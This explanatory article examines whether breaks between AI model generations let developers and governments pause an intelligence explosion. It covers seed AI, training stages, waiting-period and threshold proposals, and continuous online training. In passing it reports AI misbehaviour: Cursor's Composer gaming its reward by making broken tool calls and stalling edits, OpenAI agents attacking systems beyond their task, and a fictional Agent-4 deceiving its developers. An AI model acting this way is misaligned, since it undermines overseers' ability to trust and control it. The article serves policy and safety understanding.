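# Whether successive AI model generations give humans points at which to pause an intelligence explosion

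## What a model generation is, and where development can stop

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, so that capabilities advance far more quickly than human research could advance them. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it has become a practical concern because AI companies now use their models to help with the research behind the next ones. Between one model and the next there is a break when a training run ends, staff test the result, and someone decides whether to put it to work. Some people who study AI risk think these breaks give humans recurring chances to test, halt or redirect the process. Others think continuous training, quicker releases and competition between companies will eliminate them.

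### From Good's argument to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the repetition is only implicit in this argument. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Nothing in the argument fixes how long a step takes. Ord calls the time between putting a model to work on research and putting its improved successor to work the generation time.

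Writers usually call this mechanism recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI improves the AI that does the improving. They differ widely on how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. Ord uses it whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Writers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

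An influential early picture of the process had a single program editing itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand and recursively improve itself. People would write the first version, which might have very little intelligence. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry, the program would then rewrite its own source code without human intervention, over many iterations, until it reasoned at the human level or beyond. Yudkowsky advised designers to plan for a rise to superintelligence in weeks or hours, with no human input during the changes, and not to count on anyone being able to "pull the plug" on the first version. He offered this as engineering caution, like designing a bridge for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects, but he also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

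Good wrote in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells the argument as one about machines smart enough to make themselves smarter. This small change in wording matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to stop the process partway.

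When an AI system builds a successor, the old model still runs as before, so people can compare the two models' behaviour and keep the old one if they dislike the new one. A program that overwrites itself allows no such comparison unless someone has kept a copy. A present-day model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody knows how to make a model generally cleverer by editing those numbers by hand. A model can fairly easily rewrite the code and data for training, but the improvement arrives only after a training run, on chips that somebody has to supply.

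Some AI systems already modify themselves. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) sort these systems by whether they change the prompt, a store of memories or skills, the weights, or the surrounding code that directs the model. They report that the gains from self-modification usually level off quickly, sometimes after only a few rounds. They also find that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, which is the highest of the three levels of self-modification that Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished.

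The two routes can be hard to distinguish. Yampolskiy observed that a program that improves itself enough may in effect create a different, better system. A company could also keep training one model in small steps without announcing a successor. For now, developers describe the prospect in terms of successors. Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark on a future in which "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it".

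### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models when it appears. Anthropic divides the work of developing one into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Both continue through all the stages described below, and the details differ between companies.

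The work starts with planning and small experiments. Staff choose the model's size, training data mix and computing budget, and they try out new ideas on small models first because a mistake in a full-sized run wastes a lot of time and money. Results from a series of small models also let them forecast the large model's average prediction error fairly well. They can forecast its particular skills much less well, which makes it harder to judge at this stage whether the large model will be safe.

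Pretraining, the long first stage of training, comes next. It uses very large amounts of data, mostly text and code. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that staff can return to it if hardware fails or the error suddenly jumps. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

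All later training of a base model is called post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Post-training gives a model much of its skill at long tasks, including programming, and includes most of its training to refuse harmful requests.

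Once the model is useful, and often before any public release, the company's own staff begin using it, which is called internal deployment. They may use it to write code, prepare training data, grade the output of other models or run experiments. Public release can also happen in stages, first to a few partner organisations and then to paying customers. Some companies publish the weights for anyone to download.

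Training usually continues after a model is released. An updated version adds more post-training to the existing base, so it can follow much sooner than a model that needs a new base. Strictly, only a model built on a newly pretrained base counts as a new generation, even if an update brings a large gain in ability. A new product name does not reliably indicate a new base, because companies choose names with customers in mind and do not always disclose whether the base has changed. The stages of development can also overlap, since one team may start pretraining the next model while another is still post-training the current one.

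### Five places to stop

A developer could break off this sequence at five places.

| Place | What people can examine there | What can go on after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Small experiments, forecasts, the record of earlier models | Research with existing models |
| During a training run | Checkpoints and the error curve | Research with existing models; a later restart from a checkpoint |
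| Before internal use | The trained model under test conditions | Research with older models |
| Before release | The model, and the experience of staff who have worked with it | Research with the new model inside the company |
| After release, by withdrawal | All of the above, and the model's behaviour with outside users | Internal use; any downloaded copies |

The further down the table a company stops, the more it knows about the model and the less it can prevent. A company that cancels a run before pretraining keeps a more capable model from existing, but it must base that decision on forecasts. A company that withdraws a released model knows a great deal about it but may be too late. It can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

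Training halted in the middle of a run can resume from the last saved checkpoint, which makes the halt both less wasteful and less final. The line between testing and internal use is also blurred, because the testers are mostly the company's own staff and testing is already a kind of use. In practice, the line depends on whether the model is allowed to access the company's code, research data and computing cluster, or only a closed test environment.

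This permission matters more for an intelligence explosion than public release does, because a model begins to speed up research when researchers start using it, whether or not outside customers can. Anthropic's charts list Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for the model itself. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The poll probably took place before the model's release, since Anthropic runs a fixed speed test at each model release and dates the Mythos Preview result to April.

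The fourfold figure is uncertain because it rests on people's estimates of their own output, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In the more concrete speed test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. The company also reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days.

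These are a developer's figures about its own product, and people still chose the goals in every case. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Even so, the evidence is good enough to show that a model can shorten the work on its successor while the public has no access to it. A company that withholds a model from the public on safety grounds but keeps using it in-house reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders without interrupting the loop in which each model helps build the next.

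### When a boundary is a pause point

Model development has many technical boundaries, such as each saved checkpoint, the end of pretraining, and the moment when an engineer gives staff access to the model. Software can take a model through hundreds of these without anyone checking it. A boundary becomes a pause point only if someone learns enough there to judge the system, has the authority to hold it back, and is willing to do so.

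Learning enough takes time and people who understand what they are looking at. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than the company's staff can check it. The company expects people to move towards oversight and verification if models ever take over all of development. People could then learn less from a break of the same length, because more would have happened since the last one and fewer of them would have taken part.

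The people who know about a problem may not be the ones with the authority to act on it. An engineer who sees a worrying test result may have no right to stop an expensive training run, and a regulator with power over releases might never hear of a model that the company uses only internally. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It was describing an agreement among several developers in several countries, but a single company needs to answer the same questions in advance, or the decision will fall to whoever is in charge at the time.

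A developer that has the authority to stop, and may well have the necessary information, could still be unwilling to stop at any boundary while its rivals continue. Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It also says that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change which company leads. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

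A pause or slowdown could also take effect in the middle of a generation. Ord's list of possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement includes a limit on how much capability can increase per month and enforced pauses at set levels of capability. The breaks between generations attract attention because they already occur as a by-product of how companies train models.

The dispute over the value of breaks between generations is largely about what people could learn during them, who could stop development, and whether they would. Supporters expect each generation to bring a new system to test and a decision that somebody has to make. Some critics think the breaks will become too short or too blurred for people to learn anything from them. Others accept that a company could stop but doubt that it would, or that waiting would achieve much. The length of a generation and the quality of the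 tests determine what people can know at a break. Whether they would act on that knowledge depends on companies and governments, and the best evidence is what companies have done so far.

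## The case that generations give humans recurring chances to stop

A better model can speed up AI research only after a training run produces it and someone gives it access to the company's code, data and computers. A seed AI would skip both steps, because its improvements would take effect in the program that was already running. People who see model generations as chances to pause argue that a rule can apply at either step, and that the chance returns with every new model. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan that relies on this idea to some degree.

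### A finished object and an expensive decision

When training ends, a model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it further. Testers can run thousands of tasks on identical copies and repeat any test that gives an odd result. If they find something worrying, the company can keep using the old model. It would give up an improvement it does not yet rely on, which is a much smaller loss than withdrawing a system after staff have built their work around it.

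The break also lets researchers learn from the model they have just built. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three factors in developing advanced AI safely: the ability to build new capabilities safely, to track and forecast risk, and to restrain development when safety requires it. A stop between generations could help with each. Researchers could use the model's faults to improve their methods, testers could revise their estimate of the risk, and managers could hold the model back until both groups have finished.

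In a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The chance to study each new model is probably the best reason to prefer many short pauses to a single long one. Researchers who pause after each model can study the model itself, whereas a pause that begins before a certain kind of model exists would let them study only its predecessors. The drawback is that a dangerous model would already exist, and testing it could cause harm. Amodei's essay cited OpenAI agents that had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving the company Hugging Face.

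The start of a large training run gives people an earlier chance to intervene. Few companies can afford such a run, and only a handful of people in each company can approve it. To regulate frontier runs, a government would need to watch a few firms and add conditions to a decision their executives already have to make, whereas regulating every small change engineers make to AI software would require monitoring the daily work of an entire industry.

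That decision is much easier to see from inside a company than from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders never saw the original start date of a run that Anthropic postponed in late 2026, and won't see the day training begins. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In his September essay, he asked them to check training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to admitting evaluators, but the blog thezvi reports that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

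### Amodei's outline of a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes developers can build it safely. But he is convinced that they need to slow down at this stage. He outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI reports that the law would apply to companies at the frontier but not to smaller ones.

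The speed limit bears most directly on model generations. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a matter of degree. At one extreme, AI companies have for years used models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build another. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it happen. A law therefore has to draw a line somewhere between these extremes.

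Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period, and Lifland (2026) quotes its terms in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A company that had trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not immediately use it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI, so researchers could use the new model during the wait to look for its faults or improve defences.

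Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Control rods absorb neutrons that would otherwise split more atoms in a nuclear reactor, and operators push them further in to slow the reaction. The comparison suits a rule whose strength an agency can adjust. It is less apt in that fully inserted rods shut a reactor down, while a wait of fixed length leaves the AI loop running and delays each turn.

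The same delay has more effect as generations get shorter. Suppose a company takes 180 days from putting one model to work to finishing training its successor. A 60-day wait makes each generation a third longer. If AI assistance cuts the 180 days to 20, the same wait makes each generation four times as long. If each model helps to build the next, a company could advance only about six generations a year under a 60-day wait, and about four under a 90-day wait, however fast training becomes. The rule would therefore slow companies relatively little while development was slow, and most during an intelligence explosion. It would not stop older models from continuing the research during the wait, which is the main reason Gould and Bostock estimate a total delay of only about four months.

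Amodei presents the speed limit as a way to prevent full RSI, but a wait alone could not prevent it. After 60 or 90 days, a company could let the model build its successor without human involvement. To stop this, the agency would have to keep extending the wait, or the government would have to use one of the other powers in Amodei's outline.

Those powers would also apply inside the company. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model and again when they began using it internally. The assessments would cover security, monitoring and alignment (how far a model behaves as people intend). Companies would also publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to the model. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests, which according to Diario TI would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national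 security. If a model presented an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block a training run or internal use as well as a commercial release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

This would place legal duties at the points where one generation of models leads to the next, which a law on commercial releases alone would not cover. The company would face one check before committing its chips to a training run and another before using the finished model for research.

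Amodei's fifth principle adds a stop based on capability. The government would stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a set threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency, such as the government body CAISSI, would set the thresholds, and that Amodei proposes no specific values. He prefers this approach to limits on computing power, whereas Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

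Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models. He doubts that officials could avoid contested judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment science, but he would still rather they decide than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried about the assessments. He does not know how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and he doubts that mandatory tests would achieve much unless someone decides what happens after a bad result. These criticisms do not dispute that there would be points at which to stop, but they cast doubt on what would happen at those points.

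Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with it. Anthropic's record on letting states go further is mixed. Diario TI notes that a draft bill from the company, which became known in October 2026, sought to override state laws.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and condemns it as hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic can use the model for security, alignment and other safety work as soon as it approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model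 training by six weeks*.

Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and acknowledges that it falls far short of what he wants from the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. He argues that even a limited delay, starting at 14 days, keeps a new model from immediately working on the next generation. But a chain of models could still advance 26 times a year under this rule, as calculated above, so it would hardly restrain a very fast loop.

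The rule may be more useful as practice. To follow it, Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier, record when their training ended, and keep some staff from using a model for one purpose while their colleagues use it for another. Nobody knows how well a large company can do this, and it would be better to find out before a law depends on it. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, also sees value in the practice.

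The exemption for safety work will probably be the hardest part to enforce. Researchers need to use a model to find its faults, so a complete ban would defeat much of the purpose of waiting. But some safety work also improves capabilities. For example, a better method of scoring a model's answers can make the next model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides for itself whether such work counts as safety work. Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, and its author describes an agent that twice ignored an instruction written in capitals. He puts more trust in software that blocks the forbidden action. Anthropic could partly answer this objection by building the restriction into its access controls and letting embedded evaluators inspect the records.

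Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, likes the idea of a 60-day wait but would count it from the model's public release. AdamYedidia (2026) summarises his reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Users may get round a released model's safeguards and do harm with it, but using the model to build its successor is even more dangerous. A company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should therefore not use that model to build the next one.

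Patel's version would give outsiders a known date to count from and a model they could examine. It would also make it harder for a company to get far ahead of the public by keeping its best models in-house. Patel thinks companies could become tempted to do this because releasing ever more advanced models may prove very unpopular. But companies eager to use a model in research would have a new reason to release it early, perhaps before they could prevent misuse. The proposal works only if the company or a regulator is willing to hold back a model that isn't ready for release, even though this also delays its use in research.

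Amodei hopes that voluntary measures such as the 14-day rule will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He does not think this is enough, because a single company that refused could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

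### A training cap that rises in steps

Amodei's waiting period applies to each company's models separately. An earlier proposal, rolling thresholds, would put the whole industry on one timetable. Regulators would limit the size of training runs and raise the limit in steps, for example threefold each year. Companies would want to start as soon as the limit rose, so most would train their largest models at about the same time. After a period of testing, they would release the models together. Researchers would have time to study models of each size and develop tests based on them before any company could train larger ones.

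The fixed timetable should remove much of the pressure to hurry. A company that finished training early would gain little, since its model would still have to wait for the testing period and the common release date. Its rivals would have to wait too, so it would worry less about falling behind during testing. Testers could also compare competing models to see whether a worrying trait came from one company's methods or appeared in all models of that size.

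One critic asked why the limit had to rise in jumps. Threefold growth in a year is about 10 per cent a month, so regulators could raise the limit a little every month or even every week. Each company would still have a fixed period for training and testing, which on this view is what discourages rushing, but companies would not all have to follow the same schedule.

The proposer granted that a smoother rise might make testing more reliable. Tests developed on one model are more likely to work on the next if the two are close in size, while a threefold jump leaves more room for abilities that nobody thought to test for. But a smooth rise would bring back some of the rush to release, because every company would want to launch its model before the rising limit made it outdated. Testers would also lose the side-by-side comparison. A regulator would have to choose between long breaks followed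 by large jumps and small jumps with no common break.

### Limits set relative to people

OpenAI's plan would tie stops to capability rather than dates. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it vastly exceeded their understanding. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) may become relative to humans. The limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

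To define the thresholds, Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N fragments, it is

exp[ −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations. A lower figure is better. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on the measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

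Perplexity is especially useful for stopping before a dangerous model exists, because it is a form of average prediction error, which developers can forecast fairly well from small models. A company might therefore know before pretraining that a planned run would cross a threshold.

The measure also has serious weaknesses. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who presented the idea in an essay on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures either, because the company derives them from its internal code.

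At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would concentrate on monitorability, or how reliably people can keep track of what a model is doing. Their reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki wanted developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold would require. Monitorability is a sensible place to begin, since people who cannot follow a model's behaviour will learn little from testing it, however long the pause. The limit relative to human intelligence would matter later. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitorability and alignment to constrain progress in the near term and says society will soon have to decide how much smarter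 than people it wants AI to become.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit in their plan should lie, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. They rely on standards that companies would share and give governments no specific role. Amodei, who welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one, would give the decision to public agencies with legal powers. His plan is more likely to restrain a company that does not want to stop.

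### What counts as a new model

Each of these plans needs someone to decide when a model is new enough, large enough or capable enough to trigger a stop. Amodei's waiting period depends on "significantly greater capabilities", not a newly pretrained base, so a large update to an existing model could trigger it without strictly being a new generation. The wording is less helpful if a company makes many updates that are each too small to count. Lifland's estimate of the delay assumes the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. An agency could reduce the problem by comparing each update with the last model that had completed a full wait, so small gains would add up.

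Rolling thresholds would be less vulnerable to this kind of slicing, because regulators would set the timetable. But that plan works only if the size of a training run is a good guide to how dangerous the resulting model is. If companies found better algorithms, or got more from post-training, they could build much more capable models without exceeding the limit.

OpenAI's thresholds depend least on generations. In principle, a company could measure a checkpoint in the middle of a run and stop there. But perplexity mainly tracks what a model gains in pretraining. If a company kept the same base model and improved it through reinforcement learning, it could make large gains that barely changed perplexity, so it would have to rely mostly on the "other evaluations" to detect them.

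Anthropic has also introduced a check that does not need a finished model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and monitorability before using them in training. This could catch a risky change between generations, but staff would have to judge the change before seeing its full effect on a large model.

The hardest judgement comes when a wait is about to end. According to Business Standard, developers have no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 or 90 days would end whether or not testers had answered that question. If they had not, an official would have to extend the wait or block the model's use on incomplete evidence, while the company pressed to use it.

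## The case that improvement becomes continuous and the stops disappear

Amodei's waiting period begins when a company finishes training a new model, and his risk assessments are due when the company starts a training run or begins using the trained model. These rules depend on training having a beginning and an end. If an AI system improved a little at a time and never reached a final version, people would have no obvious moment to step in. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have improved this way, and some forecasters expect trained models to come close to doing so.

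### Why a seed AI would not have to wait

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that if a program's intelligence lies in source code that it can read and change, each improvement helps it find the next one. Nobody then has to collect data, reserve thousands of chips for a training run, prepare a product for customers or approve the change, unless the designers have built in an approval restriction that the program cannot bypass. Yudkowsky has contrasted this with human progress, in which people keep improving their tools and methods while their brains stay much the same.

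In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the argument in terms of investment. An AI can use some of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, then invest the extra thinking these allow in further improvements. If each round makes a larger one possible, progress accelerates. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, progress slows. Yudkowsky treated the size of these returns as an open question. Stops would remain where the AI needs faster computers, because those come from factories that take time to build and that people run. Only the purely software part of the loop could proceed without human consent at every step.

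Even that part would proceed in steps. A program that edits itself has to find a possible change, write it, check that it helps and switch to the new version. The check is explicit in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. According to Zhang and colleagues, the machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Instead of proving that their changes help, working systems test them against benchmarks that people designed.

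Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI that improves its own files, known as a seed AI, and for one that builds a new system. The differences that matter for pausing the process are how long each step takes and who decides whether the next one may begin. Building new systems would become much like a seed AI improving itself if the steps became very short and software made that decision.

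### How a trained model could keep changing

Post-training has no natural end, because developers can always add another round of tasks. They stop when the gains flatten, the budget runs out or a release date arrives. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

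A company can improve its models a great deal without a new generation in the strict sense. OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pretraining, the long first stage of training, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Ord suspects that the way OpenAI took the measurements explains the shape of the curve. In any case, pretraining still matters, because it has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

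Developers can also replace checkpoints more often. An online model is a file of weights on the company's servers, and engineers can load a newer file without changing the product's name. If companies fully test only named releases, those tests will cover a shrinking share of the changes. OpenAI prepared for this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. According to AINews, the company expected more frequent updates that depended less on major training runs, and it expanded its automated tests to keep up.

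A company can train a model on data from its daily use. The company records what users accept, correct or reject, turns those reactions into scores and uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. It then releases the adjusted model to the same users and collects their reactions for the next round. Release becomes a step in training, so the company has to keep releasing new versions for the training to continue.

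Developers can even change an AI system without changing the model's weights. They can rewrite its instructions, give it new tools, add to its memory of past work, or improve the program that divides a job among several copies. A model can make some of these changes itself. For example, an AI system called the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code that directs its own work. Such changes require no training run and take effect the next time the system starts, so they are the closest existing equivalent of a seed AI.

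These loops usually stall. Zhang and colleagues explain that, without outside feedback, present models are poor at finding their own reasoning errors and often make their answers worse when they revise them. A loop can therefore run without people when a computer can check the result, such as whether code runs faster and still passes its tests. If only an experienced researcher can tell whether an idea was worth pursuing, the loop has to wait for one.

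### Agent-2

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a company might combine these methods. In January 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is post-training a model called Agent-2 with help from the model's predecessor. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously, with no plan to finish, by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of difficult tasks. Every day it replaces the weights with a version that has learned from data the previous day's version produced. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, where it roughly triples the pace of the company's work on algorithms.

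In this story, the model is never complete, and outsiders have no release to wait for. A safety team that spent three weeks testing Agent-2 would report on a version 21 updates old. Amodei's waiting period would face an extreme form of the problem of updates too small to count.

In the scenario, people still have a chance to stop after training has become continuous, but they need to notice something wrong first. OpenBrain goes on to build Agent-3 and Agent-4, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4 despite evidence that the model is deceiving its developers, and in the other it slows down. The decision comes when researchers discover the deception and does not depend on a training run ending.

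### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already updates models from live use. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how it does this for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor wanted it to keep quiet when a suggestion was unlikely to be useful. In a simplified version of the scoring, the model receives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

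0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises its score will stay silent when p is lower.

Cursor's training method requires frequent releases. It uses the current model's suggestions to calculate how to adjust its weights. Once the weights change, the old suggestions are no longer valid for calculating the next adjustment, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh data. In September 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours, fast enough for 12 to 16 rounds a day. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

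Cursor has since used a similar method on Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They collect billions of fragments of text from users' sessions, turn the users' reactions into scores, and update the weights. They then test the new version and deploy it if it has not become significantly worse. Each round therefore includes a point at which Cursor can reject the update. But the tests they describe check for lost performance, and all the testing has to fit into a few hours, which leaves no time for the long study of each model that Amodei hopes for.

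Composer also learned to exploit its scoring. Cursor's software discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking users to clarify their instructions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the scoring.

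As the second problem shows, a model can drift a long way in small steps. A test that compares each version only with the previous one may find nothing wrong at any step. A fixed older version would again be a better baseline, but developers would still have to know which behaviour to measure.

Neither product comes close to an intelligence explosion. In Cursor's comparison of versions, the edits that remained in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are small, though useful for a commercial product. But the two products are evidence that a company can keep training a model on live use, at very large scale, with several releases a day.

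The method may be harder to apply to AI research. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer but less frequent as models take on longer jobs and report back every few hours or less often. A research project may take weeks to show whether it was a good idea, so a model could not learn from the result overnight. Agent-2 avoids part of this problem by training on tasks that software can score. Daily updates would matter as much as they do in the scenario only if skill at those tasks carried over to research.

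### What frontier developers do in 2026

Jain called Cursor's approach unusual in 2025. Most other companies trained on fixed datasets or paid people to rate answers, and they released a new named model every few months. OpenAI's practice still had distinct stages in November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and it needs a safety review before each move. The company also says that training frontier models without live internet access is responsible. Recorded conversations could still enter the training data, but training without live access makes a tight loop like Cursor's difficult.

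Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that advances in algorithms can blur the stages of training, but that people can still separate creating a base model from later efforts to draw out its abilities. If he is right, pretraining will remain a recognisable event for some time, even if post-training has no clear end.

Frontier developers do train models further based on how they perform in use, but in the best-documented case people controlled the process and it included a stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff tried on long tasks inside the company. They saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring.

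In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh, 2025), Patel doubts that present models can learn from experience as a human employee does. His evidence is how AI companies spend their money. They pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a browser or a spreadsheet, which would be pointless if a model could soon learn those skills on the job. He accepts one objection for common tools, which is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Models have advanced a good deal since he wrote, but the companies still release them in distinct versions.

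Frontier development therefore lies somewhere between separate generations and Agent-2. Companies keep post-training old base models and release updates often, but they still hold reviews between stages. They say much less about how often they change the models their own researchers use, which would be the most useful figure for judging how close they are to OpenBrain.

### Stops tied to compute, time or capability

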